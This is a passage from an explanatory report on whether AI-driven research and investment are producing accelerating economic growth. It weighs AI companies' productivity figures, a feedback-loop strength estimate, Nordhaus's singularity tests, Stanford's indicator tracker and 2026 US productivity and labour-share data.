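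Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from tasks with checkable answers. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can work on several models at once. The recent fall in METR's doubling time does not show that generations are getting shorter, because larger improvements per generation could equally have caused it. Only shorter generations would move AI closer to meeting Ord's condition for a singularity.

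AI progress could be fast even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, progress that would take human researchers a decade would take a year.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much their systems help with research. The table lists the main figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collected, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic's models.

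| What was measured | Source of the measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain that staff reported from using Claude | Anthropic, April 2026 | About 4-fold |
| Code that each engineer added per day | Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8-fold |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | Anthropic, April 2026 | 64%, up from 50% for 2025 models |
| Share of research computing used to run AI on internal coding | OpenAI, July 2026 | Up 100-fold in six months |
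| Productivity gain that technical workers reported from using AI | METR, May 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Growth in a composite of Anthropic models' test scores since October 2025 | METR, October 2026 | 1.9 times as fast as before |

The gains get smaller as the measures get closer to actual progress in AI. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code and reported a fourfold gain in productivity, while its models' test scores improved 1.9 times as fast. The measures cover different periods, but a weak link would produce this pattern. Writing code is only part of research, and some of the extra code may be of little value. Even the 1.9-fold increase is not all due to AI doing research, because computing power and staff have been growing too. Its confidence interval is also too wide to show whether progress has doubled in speed.

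OpenAI's 100-fold increase measures an input. It suggests the company finds AI increasingly useful for research, but the share may have started very low, and OpenAI could increase it even if each extra hour of AI work helped less than the last. The slower improvement on OpenAI's own research tasks, which Naam compared with METR's chart, is more direct evidence about output.

Test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are similarly uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Optimisation is unusually easy for a computer to check, so progress there may not carry over to choosing a research direction or working out why a large training run failed.

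The 64% result bears more directly on judgement because it compares Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. But somewhat better decisions don't necessarily lead to much faster progress, especially if experiments take weeks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that AI is already speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

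### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used some of these figures to estimate the strength of the software feedback loop. The lead author works at METR, and the other eight are economists from METR and several universities. They call acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI progress would keep speeding up without any more human researchers or computing power. The calculation is

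strength = r × extra research per point of capability × points gained from better software

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of computing power has come with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

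If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, so each improvement in software leads to another that is a little over half as large. For the loop to have a strength of 1, productivity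 would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, the strength would be only 0.28. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the last eight of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would have been worth about 19%, enough to meet the condition.

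The result is just as sensitive to r. The tripling of software efficiency each year comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the initial training of models. Anson Ho's 2026 estimate, which covers every stage of development, is a tenfold improvement each year. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the strength about 1.2, above the threshold. But OpenAI's rapidly growing use of AI for coding suggests that research effort has recently grown faster than that, which would lower r. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

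In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much more capable AI speeds up software progress. A randomised trial that gave research teams successive versions of the same model could measure this effect more reliably than asking staff how much AI helps them. A gain well above 15% per point, measured in finished research instead of code, would be strong evidence that the loop had become self-sustaining. Repeated gains of only a few per cent would suggest that it was still far from self-sustaining.

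Even a feedback strength above 1 might not last. Suppose AI makes one part of training a model much more efficient but can't improve another part that uses half the computing power. By the weak-link formula, total efficiency can then at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It would follow an S-curve, but while it lasted it could look like a self-sustaining acceleration.

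Better software may also need more chips to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software for the initial training of models has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If new methods work well only in ever larger models, researchers could keep inventing them without making AI much more capable, because companies would lack the computing power to use them. The difference may instead exist because researchers expected to have more chips and so developed methods for large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different improvements.

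The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data. That loop could help sustain acceleration if software research alone were too weak, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly.

Conversely, software research could accelerate without much affecting the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, than across everything people pay for. AI systems might then become extremely good at making other AI systems more efficient while improving only gradually at running a hospital or managing a building site.

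## Which economic statistics would separate the two?

National statistics can show whether faster AI progress has spread to the rest of the economy. Since 2019, US labour productivity has grown faster than in the decade before, workers' share of income has fallen to a record low, and companies have multiplied their spending on computers. Both a hyperbola and the rising half of an S-curve predict these trends. Statistics could tell them apart by showing, for example, whether growth keeps rising once most firms use AI, and whether factories gain as much as offices.

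### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021) proposed six tests of whether computers were about to make growth accelerate, and applied them to US data up to about 2015. Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year. In his model, growth rises without limit but never becomes infinite at a finite date.

In the model, people work with information capital (computers and software) that gets 10% better every year. The result depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour:

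capital's income / labour's income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Effective capital adjusts for quality, so a computer that is twice as good counts as two. Nordhaus's main simulation sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, at 1.25. The ratio of capital income to labour income is then proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power 0.2, so each doubling of effective capital per worker raises the ratio by 15%. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, and growth accelerates as it does in an economy where machines do all the production and keep improving. If σ were 0.8, each doubling would lower the ratio by 16%, and better computers would eventually add almost nothing to output because labour would limit it.

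Growth in the simulation passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. With σ at 1.25, raising that share from 40% to 80% takes an almost 8,000-fold increase in effective capital per worker, so growth takes about 70 years to become enormous even though computers improve quickly.

| Test | Reasoning | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (σ above 1) | Otherwise scarce labour limits output | σ is near 1, and could be on either side |
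| Productivity growth rises | Faster growth has to show up in output per worker or TFP | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Improving machines replace labour | Up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Information capital accumulates quickly | Capital has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 |
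| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It improves faster than buildings or vehicles | Rising slowly |
| Productivity accelerates outside the computer industry | Improvements in computers that statistics miss would show up in the industries that use them | No broad acceleration up to 2014 |

Only the two rising shares pointed towards a singularity, and only weakly. Nordhaus extended their trends and estimated that capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

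*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, lists two further predictions, that capital should become very cheap and that wages should grow faster. Wages in Nordhaus's simulation eventually grow by 200% a year, because even a tiny share of enormous output is a lot of money. But wage growth was slowing, and the price of capital other than computers was falling only slowly.

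The estimate of 2100 assumes that capital's share keeps rising at a constant pace, but in an acceleration that share would rise faster and faster. The tests also depend on one model. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a response to the 2015 draft, Robin Hanson counted four of the draft's six predictions as having the wrong sign. That is evidence against the model, but not against every route to rapid growth. For example, a σ below 1 would fail Nordhaus's first test without ruling out the kind of explosion that Farboodi and colleagues describe.

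### How long could an acceleration stay hidden?

A more serious objection is that economy-wide statistics would lag behind a change that begins inside the AI industry. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, GDP could look fairly normal for most of the six years before the singularity.

The warning might be short. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of GDP and doubles in size every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 2%. GDP grows by about 3% in the first year, 4% in the second, 6% in the third and 9% in the fourth. Few economists would see anything unusual in the first two years. This example assumes that spending on AI doubles each year. If the price of AI halved whenever its quantity doubled, its share of spending would stay at about 1% and it would never add much more than a percentage point to growth.

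Normal GDP growth is good evidence that an economy is not in the late stages of explosive growth, but poor evidence that such growth isn't starting. Measures of research automation should change sooner, though they can't show whether faster research will affect the rest of the economy.

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates Nordhaus's approach every month with 12 indicators. Its researchers, who include Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell, chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, so the tracker is open to the same objection about lags.

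The Stanford team kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. They dropped the elasticity of substitution because it is hard to estimate regularly, and unmeasured productivity because official accounts leave it out by definition.

They also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because an acceleration could push it either way. Companies might first build many machines that add little to output, which would raise the ratio. Later, each machine would produce more and more, which would lower it. Even the past trend depends on how statisticians measure capital. Nordhaus found that capital had grown slightly more slowly than output. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity, output, and inputs*, output per unit of capital fell by 0.5% a year from 1987 to 2024, so capital grew faster than output. The Bureau measures the services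 that capital provides each year, which gives more weight to equipment that wears out quickly, such as computers.

The network-adjusted private capital share is the most original of the added indicators. It measures the fraction of spending on a product that becomes income for owners of capital, counting every supplier. Suppose a company buys a server for $10,000, and the wages paid by the server's maker and all its suppliers, from the chip factory to the mine, add up to $3,000. The other $7,000 went to owners of capital, so the share is 70%. At 100%, machines could build more machines without any human work.

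The table gives the readings for 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Grade | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively so |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
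| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak earlier this century |
| Information equipment's share of business equipment | Mild | Back to early-2000s levels |
| Software's share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research capital's share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
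| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |

To grade an indicator, the team fits a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates the typical size and persistence of its fluctuations. They then simulate many paths after 2019 in which the indicator fluctuates around its 2010 trend value, with no further upward or downward trend. If the actual one-year average is higher than at least 95% of the simulated paths, the indicator counts as strong evidence of a transformation. Between 80% and 95% it counts as mild evidence, and at 20% or below as contradictory.

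If nothing had changed since 2010, an average of about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would be mild or strong by chance, and another 2.4 would be contradictory. In fact, six are mild or strong and none are contradictory. Chance would not usually produce this result if the indicators were independent, but several of the six overlap, since three measure information capital or software.

The method also treats the continuation of an old trend as evidence. An indicator that has risen at the same pace since before 2010 can earn a strong grade. Both strong indicators fit this description, so neither is a sign that anything changed when AI arrived. The indicators that measure growth directly are all neutral, and the team sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

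In an earlier version of the tracker, the grade for interest rates was neutral and the other 11 grades were the same. That version also included a warning that its indicators would be consistent with an explosion but would not prove that one was coming.

### Productivity and income in 2026

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly rates are volatile, and over the full year productivity rose 2.1%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That only returns growth to its average since 1947, which is also 2.2%.

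The next table compares average annual growth over longer periods. The figures cover private nonfarm business, except that labour productivity for 2025 covers all nonfarm business.

| Period | Labour productivity | TFP | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% | −0.7% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% | −0.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% | −0.3% |
| 2019–2024 | 2.1% | 0.9% | −0.1% |
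| 2025 | 2.3% | 0.8% | −0.1% |

Productivity grew faster in 2000–2007 than it has since 2019. Economists usually credit computers and the internet with much of that surge, which ended after a few years, after which growth fell below its earlier rate. So seven years of growth faster than today's could still be part of an S-curve.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better test of new technology than labour productivity, which also rises when companies give each worker more equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP growth slowed in 2025 for the second year in a row. The yearly figures in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, are 3.9% for 2021, −1.1% for 2022, 1.6% for 2023, 1.5% for 2024 and 0.8% for 2025. The 2021 and 2022 figures mostly reflect the pandemic. Growth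 then slowed from 2023 to 2025 while AI spending soared, which is hard to reconcile with AI already driving an economy-wide acceleration.

Workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had earlier put the second quarter at 52.8%. Since 53.0% is now the record low, a September revision must have raised the second-quarter figure to about that level or higher. The first-quarter share, reported as 54.1%, was also a record low at the time (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). The 60% used in growth models follows a different definition and is not directly comparable.

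Capital's share by this measure is 47%. If it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus used for his forecast, it would reach 80% in about 2097, so the record low in the labour share has hardly changed the date he forecast. To reach 80% by 2040, capital's share would have to rise by about 2.4 points a year, five times as fast.

Investment has changed much more. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'I don't think there's a floor'* that US net imports of large computers, a category that includes AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year in 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026. That is about 1.4% of GDP. Yet on the Stanford tracker, information equipment's share of business equipment has only recovered to its level of the early 2000s. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of income had fallen since 2000. A larger stock of computers doesn't by itself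 show that the fall has ended, because companies can buy servers years before the servers earn much.

### How much of this comes from AI?

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the recent productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting by companies that hired too many people during the pandemic, and capital spending.

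A rough calculation supports him. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If AI raised productivity on that work by 35%, the gain in their modest scenario for 2030, it would have added about 0.25% to TFP in total. The gap between 2.2% and 1.5% annual growth since 2019 adds up to nearly 5%. AI might also have contributed through investment in data centres, but people still use it for too few tasks to explain most of the improvement.

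Weak hiring can also make productivity look better for a while. Hours worked rose only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output rose 2.3%. Either automation or a shortage of workers could cause that. The US labour force shrank by about a million people in the year to November, and economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). If companies were replacing people on a large scale, unemployment should have risen, but it held at 4%. Surveys may also miss some immigrant workers, in which case statisticians would count what those workers produce but not their hours, and measured productivity would be too high.

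Revisions to productivity data are large compared with the signal economists are looking for. The September revision raised estimated productivity growth for both 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 percentage points, and cut the 2025 figure for nonfinancial corporations from 2.9% to 2.1%. By comparison, the hyperbola in the opening section adds 0.23 percentage points to average growth over its first ten years.

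Most of the investment boom does not show up in GDP because the equipment is imported. When an American company imports a $1 million server, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for the import, so GDP does not change. The purchase raises GDP only later, when the server helps produce something. The accounts should therefore show heavy investment and modest growth at this stage, whichever forecast is right.

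### Which indicators can tell the forecasts apart?

The table sets out what each forecast implies. "Levelling off" here means a level effect.

| Indicator | If acceleration continues | If AI's effect levels off | Current reading | Other possible causes | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls back | 2.1% over the past year | Weak hiring, revisions | Only once most firms use AI |
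| TFP growth | Keeps rising in most industries | Rises for a time | 0.8% in 2025 | Recoveries, measurement errors | Only once most firms use AI |
| Labour's share of income | Falls towards zero | Steadies or recovers | 53.0%, a record low | Higher profit margins, changing mix of industries | Only over many years |
| Investment in computers | Keeps rising relative to output | Peaks and falls back | Server imports up about ninefold since 2023 | A speculative boom | No |
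| Electricity generation | Grows faster and faster | Grows faster for a time | Slightly above average growth | Electric cars, weather | No |
| Output per unit of capital | Rises for many years | Returns to its old trend | Down 0.1% in 2025 | Business cycle | Yes, but late |
| Spending on work that AI makes cheap | Holds its share or gains | Loses share to work people still do | Slow shift towards costlier goods up to 2012 | Ageing, rising incomes | Yes |
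| Manufacturing productivity | Rises along with office productivity | Lags behind | Up 0.4% over the past year | Demand, trade policy | Yes |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Approaches 100% | Stops well short of 100% | Flat or slightly falling | Profit margins at chip companies | Yes |

Productivity growth becomes more useful for telling the two forecasts apart as adoption nears completion. If AI use spreads along a logistic curve, its contribution to growth peaks when half of firms have adopted it. By the time 90% have, the contribution is only about a third of its peak. If productivity growth were still rising at that point, the increase would have to come from something else, such as faster research or machines taking over new kinds of work. This test isn't possible yet, because people use AI for only about a tenth of the work it can already do. Even in Korinek and colleagues'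 extreme scenario, that proportion doesn't reach 60% until 2030. A newer generation of AI might also start to spread before the last one finished spreading, so economists would need to follow the same uses of AI over time.

Spending patterns show whether weak links are limiting growth. Suppose AI does tasks that earn a third of national income, σ is 0.5, and machines take over no other tasks. If AI becomes twice as productive, the share of income earned by those tasks falls from 33% to 20%, and if it becomes four times as productive, to 11%. Further improvements then matter less and less. If the share held steady or rose while AI kept getting cheaper, either σ would be at least 1 or machines would be taking over new tasks fast enough to offset the decline.

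Nordhaus ran a version of this test on 89 categories of US consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. People tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which slowed overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was a partial exception. Services such as telecommunications and internet access took a rising share of spending as their prices fell, but the six kinds of information technology he examined separately showed no consistent pattern. Even if people spent more and more on whatever became cheaper, growth would only rise towards the growth rate of the fastest-improving industry and then level off. Growth can keep accelerating only if machines also replace labour in production.

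The same reasoning applies to the labour share. When machines get better at the tasks they already do, they get cheaper, so with σ below 1 their share of income shrinks. Their share is now 47%, and with σ at 0.5, doubling their productivity would cut it to 31% unless they took over new tasks at the same time. A labour share that fell and then recovered while AI kept improving would be good evidence that weak links were limiting growth. A fall that continued for decades would mean that machines were taking over new tasks faster than spending shifted towards the rest.

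Physical work matters because, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, even infinite productivity in cognitive work alone would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Factories show little sign of AI so far. Manufacturing productivity rose 1.8% in 2025 but only 0.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 it rose in only 39 of 80 detailed industries, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Earlier results were worse. The bureau found that total factor productivity (TFP) fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023, after falling in 65 the year before.

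The capital share in electronics comes closest to measuring the feedback loop in which machines build machines. But profits count as capital income, so a chip company that doubled its prices would raise the share without replacing any workers. Yet the share has stayed flat or fallen slightly during a boom in demand for chips, when higher profits could have raised it.

Output per unit of capital would clearly distinguish the two forecasts, but only at a late stage. The US capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth can stay at 30% only if the capital stock is worth about seven months of output. If they invested half of output, the capital stock would be worth about 17 months of output. Each dollar of capital would therefore have to produce two and a half to six times as much as it does now. A one-off gain in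 total factor productivity (TFP) also raises output per unit of capital, but new investment then brings it back down. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that output per unit of capital rose 5.3% in 2021, when businesses reopened after the pandemic, and has changed by less than 1% in every year since.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for, so it can miss much of the benefit when AI makes something free. If someone uses a chatbot to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant $300, GDP falls by $300 even though the return still gets done. Statisticians also struggle to adjust prices for changes in quality. Nordhaus found that official figures had underestimated growth in several industries, and mobile phones are a clear example.

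The productivity figures also exclude farming, government, nonprofit organisations and households, which together make up about a quarter of GDP. If AI helped a public school teach better or a nonprofit hospital treat more patients, the improvement would not appear in the figures. And when employees spend months reorganising their work around AI, statisticians count the hours but mostly do not count the new way of working as an investment. Measured productivity can therefore be too low while firms are learning to use AI, and too high once the reorganisation pays off.

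Nordhaus points out that these errors matter only for products that people consume directly. If statisticians underestimate how much a computer has improved, but a bank uses it to serve more customers, the gain still appears as higher TFP in banking. This is the reason for his sixth test. The Stanford team plans to measure some of the missing benefits with GDP-B, a project that estimates how much people gain from goods, including free ones.

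Benefits that GDP misses could hide a moderate level effect but probably not an explosion. If free AI services were worth $2,000 a year to every American, official GDP would be about 2% too low. If that benefit had built up over five years, true growth would have been about 0.4 percentage points a year higher than the official figure. That is a large gap compared with the estimates of Acemoglu or the Penn Wharton Budget Model. But in an economy growing by 30% a year, all the new factories, houses and power stations would be hard to overlook.

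An explosion of mainly new digital products would be harder to see, because GDP growth gives little weight to anything that is almost free. Energy use doesn't depend on prices, so it offers a check, but only a partial one because computers keep getting more efficient. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s.

GDP can also overstate growth because it includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and AI chips become obsolete within a few years. If companies had to spend ever more just to replace their chips, GDP could rise faster than the income people had left to spend.

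### Results that should change people's minds

Several results over the next decade would favour continued acceleration. None has a natural threshold, so the thresholds below come from comparing current figures with past records and with what explosive growth would require.

- **Labour's share falls to about 43% by the end of 2030.** That is the pace at which capital's share would reach 80% by 2040. A fall this fast would be unprecedented, but it would count for less if profit margins explained it.
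- **TFP grows by more than 2% a year for five years and is still speeding up after people use AI for most of the work it can do.** The 2000–2007 average was 1.3%. Without the second half of the condition, a large level effect, such as the TFP gain in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, would pass this test easily.
- **Productivity rises in at least 60 of the 80 manufacturing industries for three years in a row, outside a recovery from a recession.** About half of them improved in 2025. Broad gains in factories would suggest that AI had moved well beyond office work.
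- **Output per unit of capital rises by 2% or more a year for five years.** It has fallen by an average of 0.5% a year since 1987, so a sustained rise would be a break with the past.

The evidence would favour levelling off if TFP growth fell back to its long-run average of about 0.8% by the mid-2030s, even though AI kept improving and most firms used it. The AI boom would then resemble the computer boom that ended around 2007. The case would be stronger if, by then, labour's share of income had climbed back above 55%, people were spending a shrinking part of their income on the services that AI had made cheap, and manufacturing productivity had barely changed.

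Slow growth alone would not separate the two forecasts before then, because a hyperbola that starts from ordinary growth can take decades to produce unusually fast growth. The faster forecasts are easier to test once their starting conditions are met. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity within six years of AI doing all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. If AI reached that point in 2030 and US growth was still below 5% in 2038, two years after the simulation's latest date for a singularity, that would be strong evidence against its assumptions about how quickly ideas get harder to find or how easily one task can replace another.
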